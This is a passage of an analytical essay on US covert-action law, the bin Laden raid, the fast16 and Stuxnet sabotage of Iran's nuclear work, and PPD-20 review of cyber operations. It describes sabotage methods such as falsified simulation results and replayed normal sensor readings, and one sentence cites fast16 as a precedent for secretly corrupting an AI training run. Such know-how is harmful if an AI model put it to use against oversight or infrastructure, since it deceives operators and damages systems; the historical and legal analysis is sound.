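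In exchange for this flexibility, Congress got a rule about who must approve secret activities. Chesney reads this rule as requiring the president or the secretary of defense to approve both the secret activity and the operational planning, which stops a regional commander from starting such an activity alone. Chesney relies on the Senate committee's report, which required approval "for the activities and for operational planning". DeVine quotes the conference report's wording as "for the activities and or operational planning". If the conferees meant "or", approval of the war plan might be enough. The "or" may be only a slip, but it affects the one safeguard in this part of the exception.

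The acknowledgement test depends on how one defines the overall operation. A secret strike in a country at peace with the United States could pass as part of a worldwide campaign against terrorism that the government openly acknowledges. Timing is also a problem. If a secret operation prepares for a war that never comes, it will already have happened without the public operation that was supposed to justify it.

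The law also exempts "routine support" for traditional military activities, which the CIA and other civilian agencies may provide. In 1990 the Senate committee gave examples, including false papers, foreign currency, hidden weapons, and buildings rented from owners who did not know their purpose. It did not consider it routine to recruit or train foreigners to take part, or to secretly influence officials and public opinion, and it expected a finding for these activities. According to DeVine, the Pentagon calls such work "operational preparation of the environment" and treats it as traditional military activity. If officers secretly recruited an engineer inside a foreign weapons plant to help with a possible attack, the committee would have expected a finding, but the Pentagon might not have sought one.

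Courts have not settled any of this. Brecher's *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute* found only two cases by September 2012 that had cited the statute, and neither decided whether an operation complied with it. The meaning of the exception therefore depends on what government lawyers conclude and on whether congressional committees object.

### The two routes compared

The military counterpart of a finding is an execute order, which the president or a senior military official can issue. The order may require a commander to get approval from the secretary of defense or the president before taking certain steps. It can also authorize an operation in advance, to go ahead if particular circumstances arise. The table compares the two routes under current law, using the reporting rules DeVine lists.

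| | Covert action (Title 50) | Secret military operation under the exception (Title 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president, for every finding | The president or the secretary of defense if hostilities are only anticipated; a commander may do so during open hostilities |
| Who is in charge | The CIA, unless the president picks another agency | A US military commander |
| What is written | A signed finding | An execute order |
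| Who in Congress is told | The intelligence committees, or only the Gang of Eight | The armed services and appropriations committees |
| When | Before the operation, with rare exceptions | Usually afterwards: within 48 hours for the most sensitive raids and cyber operations, every quarter for other offensive cyber operations, otherwise often in briefings on a larger campaign |

Congress added the 48-hour rules after 2012. They apply to operations to kill or capture particular people outside a declared war zone, to hostage rescues, and to cyber operations above a certain level of impact. The Pentagon must also brief the defense committees every quarter on some clandestine preparation funded under a spending authority capped at $15 million. Most of these duties did not exist when the military expanded its secret operations after 2001.

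The War Powers Resolution, which requires a report to Congress within 48 hours when troops enter hostilities, did little to make up for this. In 2011, President Barack Obama's administration argued that its continuing part in the Libyan civil war, which included drone strikes, did not amount to hostilities, partly because it exposed American forces to so little harm. By that standard, a cyberattack would almost never count as hostilities. Chesney notes the irony that an equally narrow meaning of "hostilities" would shrink the traditional military activities exception. But the administration based its argument on the history of the War Powers Resolution alone, so government lawyers can interpret the word narrowly to avoid a report under the Resolution and still interpret it broadly when applying the exception, which also removes the need for a report.

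### Special operations after 2001

The military had wanted its own capacity for secret work since the failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Tehran in 1980. The CIA had been unable to supply the agents and local support that the rescue force needed, partly because the Iranians had captured its officers and files along with the embassy. Special operations officers concluded that no organization in the government could do the job, and the military began to build abilities much like the CIA's. The CIA, in turn, became more like the military after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it acquired a fleet of armed drones and took a larger part in killing terrorists. Chesney calls this process convergence.

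The CIA and the military worked together in Afghanistan from the start. Wall (2011), in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, recounts that a CIA officer set off eight days after the September 11 attacks with boxes of cash for Afghan warlords, who would fight alongside CIA officers and Army Special Forces. The CIA drafted the plan, the military vetted it and President George W. Bush approved it. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, reportedly still asked who was in charge. If the CIA paid an Afghan commander whose men then fought for an American military objective, it was also legally unclear whether this was a Title 10 or a Title 50 activity.

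The label mattered less in Afghanistan, where the armed forces were openly at war, than in countries such as Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan, where special operations forces were also sent. A CIA team needed a finding to attack a target secretly in one of those countries, but a military team could carry out the same attack under the exception if its lawyers could connect the target to the wider war or to an approved plan. The diplomatic damage if something went wrong would be much the same in either case.

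In 2003 the Senate intelligence committee tried to close this gap by proposing to require reports to the intelligence committees on unacknowledged military activity outside any country where American forces were openly fighting. The Pentagon and the armed services committees of both chambers opposed the proposal, and it failed.

The House intelligence committee complained in 2009 that the Pentagon labeled activities as operational preparation even when they had only "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation." It said that the department had no clear principles for deciding which operations were intelligence activities. The committee repeated its complaint in 2016, which suggests that its earlier objections had little effect, and told the Pentagon "to err on the side of inclusivity" in what it reported. Both reports come from a committee that wanted more jurisdiction,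 and the operations are secret, so an outsider cannot tell how often the Pentagon stretched the label.

### The bin Laden raid

Early on May 2, 2011, Navy SEALs killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, at a compound in Pakistan. The SEALs belonged to the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the military's most secret raiding units. The next day Leon Panetta, the director of the CIA, said in a television interview that the raid was a "title 50" operation, which the president had commanded through him. He added that "the real commander" was Vice Admiral William McRaven, the head of JSOC, who was in charge of the forces that carried it out.

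The raid could probably have gone ahead under Title 10. The SEALs were military personnel, and McRaven could have reported to the secretary of defense as usual, which would have met the command test. Congress had authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, American troops were openly fighting al-Qaeda and its allies across the border in Afghanistan, and the government acknowledged the wider war. The SEALs would have flown the same mission under either title, but placing the CIA director in the chain of command brought it under Title 50.

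There were several possible reasons to prefer the CIA's authority. Brecher argues that using it would have let the United States deny the raid if it had failed, and that notifying Congress was politically shrewd. If the SEALs had died or killed the wrong people, Obama could have pointed out that members of Congress had known of the plan. Using the CIA's authority also put the agency, which had long experience with covert action, in the lead.

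Another possible reason was Pakistan's sovereignty. According to press reports that Chesney cites, JSOC needed the host country's permission for such operations and the CIA did not, though Chesney finds the legal basis for this difference unclear. JSOC units therefore sometimes preferred to work under the CIA's authority, and they did so again in Yemen that September, in the strike that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda propagandist. If the reports are right, a president could choose the military route to give Congress less notice or the CIA route to enter another country more freely, depending on which mattered more for the operation.

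The raid also fits the statutory definition of covert action awkwardly. The definition depends on whether the government intends to hide its role, but the United States announced the killing itself. The government seems to have planned to announce the raid if it succeeded and possibly deny it if it failed, and the statute does not address such a plan. The ambiguity did not weaken oversight in this case because the president followed the stricter procedure, but the same facts would also have supported using the looser one.

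### Whether the divide is a legal problem

Wall, who was the senior legal adviser to a special operations command from 2007 to 2009, considers most of the dispute confused. He argues that people who raise "Title 10-Title 50 issues" are often worried about something else. Some fear that the military's reputation will suffer if soldiers do the work of spies, while others want to protect the CIA's budget and its leading role in human intelligence. These may be good reasons for a policy, but they do not show that anyone lacks legal authority.

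Wall argues that the authority is usually clear. Soldiers who follow the secretary of defense's orders act under Title 10, CIA officers act under Title 50, and each can support the other without changing the source of their own authority. He counts an activity as an intelligence activity under Title 50, rather than a military operation, only if a member of the intelligence community carries it out and does so on the orders of the director of national intelligence. Special operations forces and Cyber Command are not members of the intelligence community, so their work for the secretary of defense is military. Covert action remains a separate category, but Wall reads the military exception to it broadly enough to include unacknowledged preparation for an anticipated conflict.

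Wall blames the confusion on Congress, whose committees divide oversight of work that the agencies do together. The House intelligence committee claims jurisdiction over the military's "intelligence-related activities," even though it does not write the budgets for them. Congress had also failed to pass an intelligence authorization bill in five of the previous six years. Wall denies that the Pentagon's secret operations escape oversight, since special operations commanders regularly brief the armed services committees. He wants Congress to assign oversight according to who funds and commands an operation, regardless of what it looks like.

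Wall is right that military personnel can lawfully do things that look like a spy's work. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, told senators in 2006 that the two kinds of activity might be "indistinguishable to the naked eye". But oversight and legal authority are not as separate as Wall suggests. The president may not authorize a covert action without a finding, so an unacknowledged military operation that falls outside the exception and has no finding is unlawful, even if the armed services committees are briefed. Wall's proposal would also let the executive branch choose its overseers by choosing the commander. Jeffrey Smith, a former general counsel of the CIA, said that government lawyers naturally preferred the Title 10 route because it avoided notifying Congress.

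Chesney accepts that the military and the CIA will keep converging and wants to adapt the rules. He would require the president or the secretary of defense to approve every unacknowledged military operation outside a combat zone. Robert Gates, as secretary of defense, had reportedly insisted on this for lethal operations, but only as a policy, which a successor could drop. Chesney would also revive the failed proposal of 2003, but with notice going to the armed services committees, whose opposition had helped defeat it. For the most sensitive cases, he suggests notifying a "Gang of Twelve", the usual eight leaders plus the committees' chief lawyers. This would partly answer the complaint that a leader who hears of a secret plan has no one to consult. His other proposals would make clear that every agency must obey the law of war wherever it applies, and would set rules for cyber operations.

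Chesney's main rule depends on a boundary that he himself shows to be unclear, and this is the best objection to it. If nobody can say where hostilities against al-Qaeda begin and end, officials can also dispute what lies outside the combat zone. Wall would add that the people in the field know whose orders they are following, so convergence is mostly a problem for the overseers. Still, an unclear boundary is a reason to ask for approval in doubtful cases, and requiring a cabinet officer to sign an order for a secret attack in a country at peace with the United States is a small burden. Congress later took a partial step with the 48-hour notices, but the defense committees receive them after an operation has happened, too late to prevent a bad one.

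### Cyberattacks as covert action by default

The tests are hardest to apply to computer networks. In 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA and the military disagreed over who should carry out attacks online. The CIA considered some of them covert action and therefore its responsibility, while the military considered them part of its fight against terrorism. Justice Department lawyers drafted an opinion that spring but avoided deciding whether attacks outside war zones were covert. They concluded, however, that such operations would require permission from countries whose servers or networks might be involved.

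The military attacked a website to disrupt plans for violence against American troops in Iraq, and the operation apparently also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. It easily fits the exception because it supported a war that Congress had authorized. Other countries might still care, because Saudi Arabia and Germany were not part of that war.

In December 2011 Congress affirmed that the Pentagon could conduct offensive cyber operations at the president's direction, under the same legal rules as for conventional weapons. It did not say whether the president had to approve each attack or could approve a category of them in advance. Brecher, then a law student at the University of Michigan, proposed a default rule the next year, after the press had linked the United States to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran. Officials would presume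 that a cyberattack was covert action and needed a presidential finding, unless Congress had already authorized force against the target. The president could establish this presumption by executive order.

Brecher gives several practical reasons for the presumption. Many cyberattacks, such as changing the records of a foreign bank that terrorists use or altering the votes in an election, do not resemble military operations. Their side effects are hard to predict, so it helps if someone outside the executive branch hears of the plan beforehand. Because spying can quickly turn into an attack, the presumption would encourage agencies to report doubtful cases. One set of rules could also apply to the CIA, the NSA and the military.

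The constitutional argument draws on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 Supreme Court case on President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the president acts against its will. Brecher reasons that a president who follows the covert action statute acts with Congress's approval, and one who ignores it when it applies is in the weakest position.

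Brecher also suggests that the statute might itself authorize cyberattacks that amount to a use of force. Congress passed it to restrain presidents after Iran-Contra, so this interpretation would reverse its purpose. Brecher concedes that the logic may seem "perverse" but replies that presidents have long treated limits on their power, including the War Powers Resolution, as confirmation of it. That behavior is a poor reason to encourage more of it. Under this interpretation, a law about informing Congress would give presidents standing permission to start hostilities after telling as few as eight members. The presumption in favor of findings does not depend on this argument and is stronger without it.

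Brecher also responded to two articles from 2010. In one, Stephen Dycus, a law professor, worried that the covert action rules required notifying too few members of Congress for Congress to have a meaningful role, and he proposed new legislation. Brecher answered that such a bill would be hard to pass and that an executive order could start a habit of reporting. In the other, Paul Walker defended a wide military exception, pointing out that armed forces have long prepared for war years in advance. Brecher replied that breaking into foreign networks years or even decades before any fighting could not plausibly count as routine support, because the exception would then leave almost nothing to report to Congress.

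Walker's point is harder to dismiss because commanders cannot wait for a war to begin before they look for a way into an enemy's air defense network. A finding for every such effort would take up much of the president's time, though general findings, like those that cover the CIA's routine work, could reduce this burden. The greater weakness of Brecher's plan is that it relies on a president to accept a limit that the next president could remove unilaterally. In 2018 Congress chose the opposite default by placing secret military cyber operations inside the traditional military activities exception.

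## The computer sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, 2005 to 2010

In June 2010 a computer security firm in Belarus examined computers in Iran that kept crashing and found a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The United States and Israel had developed the worm, which became known as Stuxnet, to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. In 2026 researchers worked out the purpose of another sabotage tool, fast16, which dates from about 2005 and was probably also aimed at Iran. Journalists have reconstructed much of how Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama approved Stuxnet, so the case shows how presidents reviewed a cyberattack while it was under way.

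Iran's nuclear program came to wide attention in August 2002, when an Iranian dissident group revealed several secret sites. Iran said it wanted fuel for power stations, but Western governments suspected it wanted a bomb. In November 2004 Iran suspended the program while it negotiated with the European Union. The talks stalled in early August 2005, and Iran announced it would begin enriching uranium at Natanz, a largely underground plant. The main fast16 program was finished on August 30, according to a timestamp in the file.

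### fast16 and the false test results

The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. One file listed software that NSA operators might find on a computer they had hacked, so that they could avoid interfering with someone else's operation. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". In 2019 Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found a copy of the program in a public collection of suspicious files. He and a colleague tried for years to decipher it, and eventually succeeded with the help of AI. They published their analysis, SentinelOne's *fast16*, in April 2026.

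The malware fast16 let engineering programs run but changed their results, whereas most malicious software steals data or stops a computer from working. fast16 also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would get the same wrong answer. A check on a separate system would have exposed the fault. Because fast16 corrupted calculations, it is a closer precedent than Stuxnet for secretly corrupting an AI training run, which is also a long computation.

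SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for programs that fast16 could have altered and found fewer than ten files that matched well. The strongest candidates included LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions, and two programs for modeling buildings and water. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis published a few days later, also described LS-DYNA as a likely target but reported no solid evidence, and expressed doubt that anyone would ever identify the physical process involved.

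Researchers identified it within only a few weeks. Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May, confirmed that the targets were LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN. fast16 interfered only when these programs were simulating the detonation of high explosives and the simulated material had reached a density that uranium attains inside an exploding nuclear weapon. In such a weapon, explosives crush a uranium core until a chain reaction begins. fast16 lowered the simulated pressure at the critical moment, so a working design could appear to fail.

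The effect on the engineers is unknown. The journalist Kim Zetter reported the views of David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zero Day, 2026). Albright said that if fast16 lowered the values by only 1 to 5 percent, the engineers would probably not have found the graphs odd, and would have wasted time and money on a fault that did not exist. But Symantec found that the code could cut some values to a tenth of the true figure or less, and thought an expert might have noticed inconsistencies.

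Symantec also found that fast16 could handle up to ten versions of the software. Its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had gone back to the old version to get rid of the strange results. If so, someone was watching which version the engineers used and adjusting the sabotage to match. The spying and the sabotage would then have been parts of one continuing operation, which is hard to fit into a law that treats them separately.

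The evidence that Iran was the target is fairly strong. SentinelOne cited public reporting that Iran had used LS-DYNA in research relevant to nuclear weapons. A review by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) describes many Iranian modeling studies, but these are recent and provide little evidence about 2005. Albright told Zero Day that academic publications show both programs were in use in Iran at the time. The focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed also suggested that Iran was the target, though Albright could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

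However, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date on the fast16 file. Israeli and German agencies believed that Iran had resumed the work in 2005. Albright thinks the work continued on a much smaller scale and only in computer simulations, which would have made the simulation software an obvious target.

It is less certain that the United States built fast16. The instruction in the NSA file fits an American tool and an ally's equally well. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "probably US in origin", while SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says only that the United States may have developed it. The safest reading of the evidence is Zetter's, that the maker was likely the United States, Israel or another ally.

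No finding for fast16 has become public. If the operation was American, it should have had one, because it was meant to set back a foreign weapons program in secret. The exclusion for intelligence gathering would not have covered fast16, which altered the engineers' results.

The fast16 and Stuxnet projects overlapped. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet's makers registered the internet addresses for controlling it in November 2005, less than three months after the date on the fast16 file. SentinelOne describes fast16 as at least five years older than Stuxnet, counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010.

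### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

A centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas at supersonic speed to separate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Natanz had thousands of them, linked by pipes into groups of 164 called cascades. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger 2012), the *New York Times* article that first described the cyber operation in detail, reports that the CIA had for years slipped faulty parts into Iran's supply chain, including power supplies that would blow up, with little effect.

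Someone had to carry Stuxnet into Natanz. *Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported that in 2004 the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked Dutch intelligence for help. The Dutch had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got inside by posing as a mechanic for a front company. The engineer sent back data that helped the developers, and later brought the worm in on a flash drive. *Zero Day* dates this delivery to autumn 2007.

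Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges in two ways. An early version closed and opened valves so that pressure built up inside the machines, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from Zetter's 2014 book. A version from June 2009 changed the machines' speed. It sped them up by about a third for 15 minutes, left them alone for about 27 days, then slowed them drastically for 50 minutes before returning them to normal speed. The changes were probably meant to make the rotors vibrate or bend until they broke. The Institute for Science and International Security described this second attack in a December 2010 report, which is partly reproduced in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a Red Cross teaching case named after Sanger's article.

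Stuxnet recorded the plant's normal readings for weeks and sent the control room signals that everything was fine during the attack, so the operators saw no sign of it on their screens. One planner told Sanger that the planners expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. The Iranians fired people, and when a few centrifuges failed, they would shut down a whole cascade to look for sabotage. Eventually they stopped trusting their instruments and posted staff inside the plant to report by radio what they saw.

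Iran's centrifuges already broke often, so more failures did not immediately suggest an attack. Slow, irregular damage also suited the aim of buying time. One participant said the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears".

### How the worm spread

There are two accounts of how Stuxnet spread beyond its target. In Sanger's, the worm was never supposed to leave Natanz. In the summer of 2010, an error in a new version let it spread to an engineer's computer that had been connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later went online outside the plant, the worm began copying itself around the world.

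Zetter's account starts a year earlier, in June 2009, when the attackers released a new version by infecting computers at outside companies that they apparently believed had links to Natanz. They hoped that employees would carry it into the plant on flash drives. This version had two more ways to spread than the last. It reached its first victim, a company called Foolad Technic, about twelve hours after the developers finished the code, according to its log files. It infected three other companies over the next two weeks. On July 22 an engineer at one of them, Neda Industrial Group, asked on an online forum why every computer at the company had the same fault, and suspected a virus that spread on flash drives.

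The log files are better evidence than officials' memories of a briefing. In the blog post *Stuxnet analysis*, a specialist in industrial control security judged the technical details in Sanger's account "almost certainly wrong in places" and guessed that senior officials had described technology they did not really understand. There may also have been a programming error, but the attackers had put Stuxnet on several companies' computers long before the summer of 2010.

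The two accounts have different implications for the review. A programming error is an accident that the president's advisers might reasonably have missed, whereas Zetter's account describes a risk that the attackers accepted when they chose how to deliver the worm. In 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security similarly noted that Stuxnet appeared to have spread well beyond its targets partly because spreading improved its chance of reaching the right machines.

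The worm's spread led the Belarusian firm to discover it. Security researchers in several countries then analyzed the code and worked out that it targeted centrifuges, but they could not tell from the code who had made it.

### Approval under Bush and Obama

Sanger's article draws on 18 months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom agreed to be named. The officials had reasons to present the decisions favorably. Senator John McCain suggested that the leaks were meant to help Obama's reelection. Sanger rejected this in an interview for PBS's *Congress Eyes Crackdown Over Leaks About Secret Programs*, saying he had pieced the story together over a long period. The article is still the fullest public account of how the presidents made their decisions.

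By 2006 Bush had few good options on Iran. European allies were divided over sanctions, and Bush's false claims about Iraq's weapons had cost him credibility. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted him to consider bombing the plants. The administration reviewed military options several times and concluded that an attack would inflame the region and might not work. General James Cartwright, head of Strategic Command, which was responsible for many U.S. nuclear forces, joined intelligence officials in proposing a cyberattack code-named Olympic Games.

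The first step was to map how the plant's computers controlled the centrifuges. Bush was skeptical but authorized the effort. After months of mapping, the NSA and Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, wrote the worm. They tested it on centrifuges of the same design as Iran's, which Libya had surrendered when it gave up its nuclear weapons program. Toward the end of Bush's term, officials spread the wreckage of a centrifuge across a table in the White House Situation Room to show him that the worm worked.

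Zero Day dates the proof earlier, to a successful test in the United States in early 2006, and reports that Bush authorized the sabotage once he understood that it could work. In Sanger's version, Bush let the project begin before anyone knew whether such an attack was possible. The difference affects what Bush approved and when, because mapping a plant can pass as intelligence gathering, which needs no finding, but damaging the centrifuges cannot. Neither account makes clear whether Bush signed a separate approval for the attack itself.

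Israel took part because it had technical skill and deep intelligence about Natanz, and because the Americans wanted to keep it from bombing the plant. Officials told Sanger that the Americans could convince the Israelis the cyberattack was working only by involving them in every part of it.

A few days before Obama's inauguration in January 2009, Bush urged him to keep two secret programs, Olympic Games and the drone strikes in Pakistan. Obama kept both. The planners of Olympic Games met him in the Situation Room, often with a huge foldout diagram of Iran's nuclear facilities. Every few weeks he received an update and authorized the next step, which was sometimes riskier than anything tried before.

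Obama told aides he worried that if the United States admitted using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use the admission to justify their own attacks. Sanger told PBS that Obama also worried an attack might harm bystanders, for example by shutting down hospitals. But Obama believed that if Olympic Games failed, Israel might attack Iran before sanctions and diplomacy had time to work.

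In the summer of 2010, CIA director Leon Panetta, his deputy Michael Morell, and Cartwright, by then the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Obama and Vice President Joe Biden that the worm had escaped. One of the briefers said they thought the Israelis had modified the code, adding that "we don't know if we were part of that activity". Biden was furious and blamed the Israelis, but Sanger found it unclear who had introduced the error.

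Obama asked whether the worm could do damage outside the plant and received hedged answers. He asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" His advisers told him it was unclear how much the Iranians knew about the code, and that the worm was still causing havoc at Natanz. Obama said he did not think they had enough information, but he ordered the attacks to continue. According to Sanger, another version of the worm stopped nearly 1,000 centrifuges within a week.

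### What is known about a finding and notice to Congress

The best public evidence for a finding is a June 2012 *Washington Post* report. It said that the CIA, under its director Michael Hayden, had "lent its covert operation authority to the program". According to the report, the NSA director, Keith Alexander, did the technical work, while the CIA and the Israelis oversaw the plans for getting into the plant. The law allows the CIA to carry out covert action only under a finding, so one probably existed. Bush could have issued a new finding or, since the CIA had been sabotaging Iranian equipment for years, extended an older one with a memorandum of notification. The government has published neither a finding nor a memorandum.

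The military route would have been hard to justify. The United States was not fighting Iran openly. Officials could have pointed to their plans for a possible strike as evidence that they anticipated hostilities, but the operation would still have failed the acknowledgement test, because the government hid its role in all of Olympic Games.

If Bush signed a finding, it should have listed the NSA and disclosed the use of a third party. The law did not require it to identify that party as Israel or to specify who would control changes to the code.

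It is less clear what Congress was told. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had chaired the Senate intelligence committee since 2009, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* in June 2012 that she was learning more from Sanger's new book than she had as chair. emptywheel's *DiFi Admits She Okayed Unleashing 21st Century WMD with Inadequate Details*, a critical blog post that quotes the interview, infers that she had received some briefing on Stuxnet but too little to judge it. It also notes that she was not among the members notified of the most sensitive operations when the program began under Bush.

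The inference is plausible, but Feinstein was talking about a whole book, which also covers drone strikes and other secret programs. Her remark does not show that either president broke the law requiring notice to Congress. She may have received a briefing that met the legal requirement but told her little, as happened to Barry Goldwater over the mining of Nicaraguan harbors.

In public, Feinstein concentrated on the leak. *Feinstein Statement on National Security Leaks* (Feinstein, 2012) referred to "alleged cyber efforts" and proposed new rules on authorized disclosures, more forceful leak investigations and more powers to prosecute leakers. None of the proposals would have given the committees more information about covert actions before they began.

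It is also unknown whether either president reported the changes made along the way. The June 2009 version, which added new ways to spread, seems significant enough to have required notice, as do some of the bolder steps Obama approved. But the list of factors that make a change significant dates from October 2010, after Stuxnet had been discovered. That list does not mention harm to bystanders' computers, though it does include the risk of exposing intelligence methods, which a worm that spreads too widely would create.

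### How much damage it did

Most estimates of the damage are around 1,000 centrifuges, but they refer to different things at different times. Zetter reports that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 984 in five months, to 3,936 in November 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security says Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and infers that they had broken. Sanger's sources say nearly 1,000 of about 5,000 were temporarily out of action in the summer of 2010.

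The 984 centrifuges equal exactly six cascades of 164, which suggests that technicians were taking whole cascades out of service, as Sanger's sources also describe. Some of those machines may have been undamaged. Cameras at Natanz showed some wreckage, but also Iranians removing centrifuges that had seemed to work well. The attackers benefited whether or not the machines were damaged, because an idle centrifuge enriches no uranium, but it would be wrong to say that Stuxnet destroyed all 984.

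The dates matter more because they bear on Obama's decision to continue the attacks after the escape. Sanger attributes the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to that decision. But international inspectors had already noticed centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate in January 2010, and both of the other counts fall before the summer. Iranian officials also pointed to an earlier attack. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that Westerners had sent a virus "one year and several months ago", which fits the June 2009 version. There may have been two separate losses of about the same size. But if Sanger's sources misdated a single loss, continuing the attacks after the escape achieved much less than they said.

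Estimates of the delay are even less certain. The Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government were skeptical, because enrichment had steadily recovered, and by 2012 Iran had enough material for five or more weapons with further enrichment. Zetter notes that daily production of low-enriched uranium was up 20 percent by June 2009 and stayed at that level all summer, even as centrifuges began to drop out of service. It is also hard to know what Iran would have produced without the attack, since its centrifuges often failed on their own. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

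The Institute for Science and International Security judged that Stuxnet had failed if it was meant to destroy all the centrifuges at the plant, but that it might have succeeded for a while if the aim was to destroy a limited number and avoid detection.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, used the facts of Stuxnet to dispute the common belief that cyberweapons favor weak attackers because they are cheap and anonymous. Lindsay argued that turning computer code into a weapon was so complex that attack was harder, and defense more feasible, than people generally assumed. Lindsay also argued that cyberweapons could slightly increase the power strong states already had over weaker ones, and that they were most attractive when deterrence was working, that is, when fear of the consequences kept both sides from open war.

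The history of Olympic Games fits Lindsay's argument well. Two of the world's most capable intelligence services needed a spy inside the plant, centrifuges that Libya had surrendered, and years of work to cause a delay whose length their own officials could not agree on. This does not show that the attack was a mistake, because a short delay may be worth a lot if the alternative is war.

The campaign also had drawbacks. Anyone could study the worm's code once it was public, and Iran announced a military cyber unit in 2011, although Sanger found little sign by 2012 that it had retaliated. Zetter (2014), in *How Obama Endangered Us All With Stuxnet*, argued that the campaign had undermined digital security everywhere. Hayden, the former CIA director, said that "somebody crossed the Rubicon" and called Stuxnet the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction.

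But the discovery of Stuxnet may have slowed Iran a little more. Zero Day reports that it left Iranian engineers suspicious of their own equipment, so that any glitch might look like sabotage. One of the main American aims was to keep Israel from bombing Natanz, and Israel did not bomb it in those years, though nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to Stuxnet.

### What the presidents' review missed

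Obama reviewed Olympic Games about as closely as a president can review a secret operation. He saw the plans, approved each step and asked about harm to bystanders. No one could later claim that the intelligence agencies had acted on their own, which had been the main complaint about covert action in the 1970s. But he got his information from people who were running the operation. When he asked whether the worm could do damage outside Natanz, it had already escaped, and three of the operation's leaders were among those who answered him.

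The risk of an escape could have been foreseen. Symantec found that the developers of fast16 had built it to spread within a target's network but not beyond it, so somebody had thought about containing such a tool by 2005. Stuxnet's developers gave up some of that control in 2009 to improve their chance of getting into the plant. A president could reasonably have accepted this trade, but no public account shows that anyone presented it to Obama as a choice. The Israelis may have changed the code without telling the Americans, in which case he could not have reviewed the change.

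Approving the attack one step at a time also made it easier to continue. At each meeting the question was whether to take the next step, and the latest damage at Natanz was a reason to take it. After the worm escaped, Obama had little time and poor information, and he feared that stopping would lead to an Israeli strike. The aim of disrupting Iran's program gave him no clear test of success, since almost any damage would have met it. One official told Sanger that the administration resisted forming a "grand theory" for a weapon whose possibilities it was still discovering. This is understandable for a new kind of weapon, but it left open the larger question of whether the sabotage's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

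An outside expert might have questioned more closely how the code could spread and what the operation was for, but secrecy kept such experts out. Officials had divided the tests on the Libyan centrifuges among several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear scientists could not work out their purpose. In October 2012 Obama signed PPD-20, which required several agencies to review offensive cyber operations before they went ahead.

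## Review by several agencies under PPD-20, 2012 to 2018

Obama had made decisions about Stuxnet on the advice of the people running it. PPD-20 gave other departments, including State, Justice and Homeland Security, a part in such decisions. EPIC, a privacy group, requested the directive's text right after Obama signed it, but the NSA refused to release it (EPIC, 2013). The public could read it only after it leaked in June 2013.

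In the directive, Obama also ordered the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director to draw up a plan identifying foreign systems that the United States should be able to attack.

### Which operations needed the president

PPD-20 left the procedures for spying mostly unchanged and set rules for offensive and defensive operations. A defensive operation acted outside the government's own networks against an imminent threat or an ongoing attack, for example by disabling a foreign server that was flooding American banks with traffic. A defensive operation that didn't break into anyone's computers was a "nonintrusive" countermeasure, the mildest kind.

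The president had to approve any cyber operation, even spying, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which meant loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, or serious harm to U.S. foreign policy or the American economy. An operation that damaged nothing could therefore still need approval if it would infuriate an ally. But the head of the agency that wanted to run the operation judged how likely such consequences were, so an optimistic agency head could keep the decision from reaching the White House.

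PPD-20 exempted activities under section 503 of the National Security Act, the covert action statute, from its review. A president could therefore have approved another operation like Stuxnet by signing a finding, without going through PPD-20, although the National Security Council would still have had to make its recommendation. In practice, the new review affected the military most.

### What the reviewers had to weigh

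Officials had to consider at least six things about a proposed operation:

- its likely benefits, compared with other ways of reaching the same goal
- its risks, including lost intelligence, retaliation, harm to the stability of the internet, damage to foreign relations and the creation of "unwelcome norms of international behavior"
- how intrusive, timely and effective its methods were
- where the effects would occur and whose computers they would touch
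- whether to ask or notify host countries and the owners of the computers
- its legal basis, and any effects on Americans

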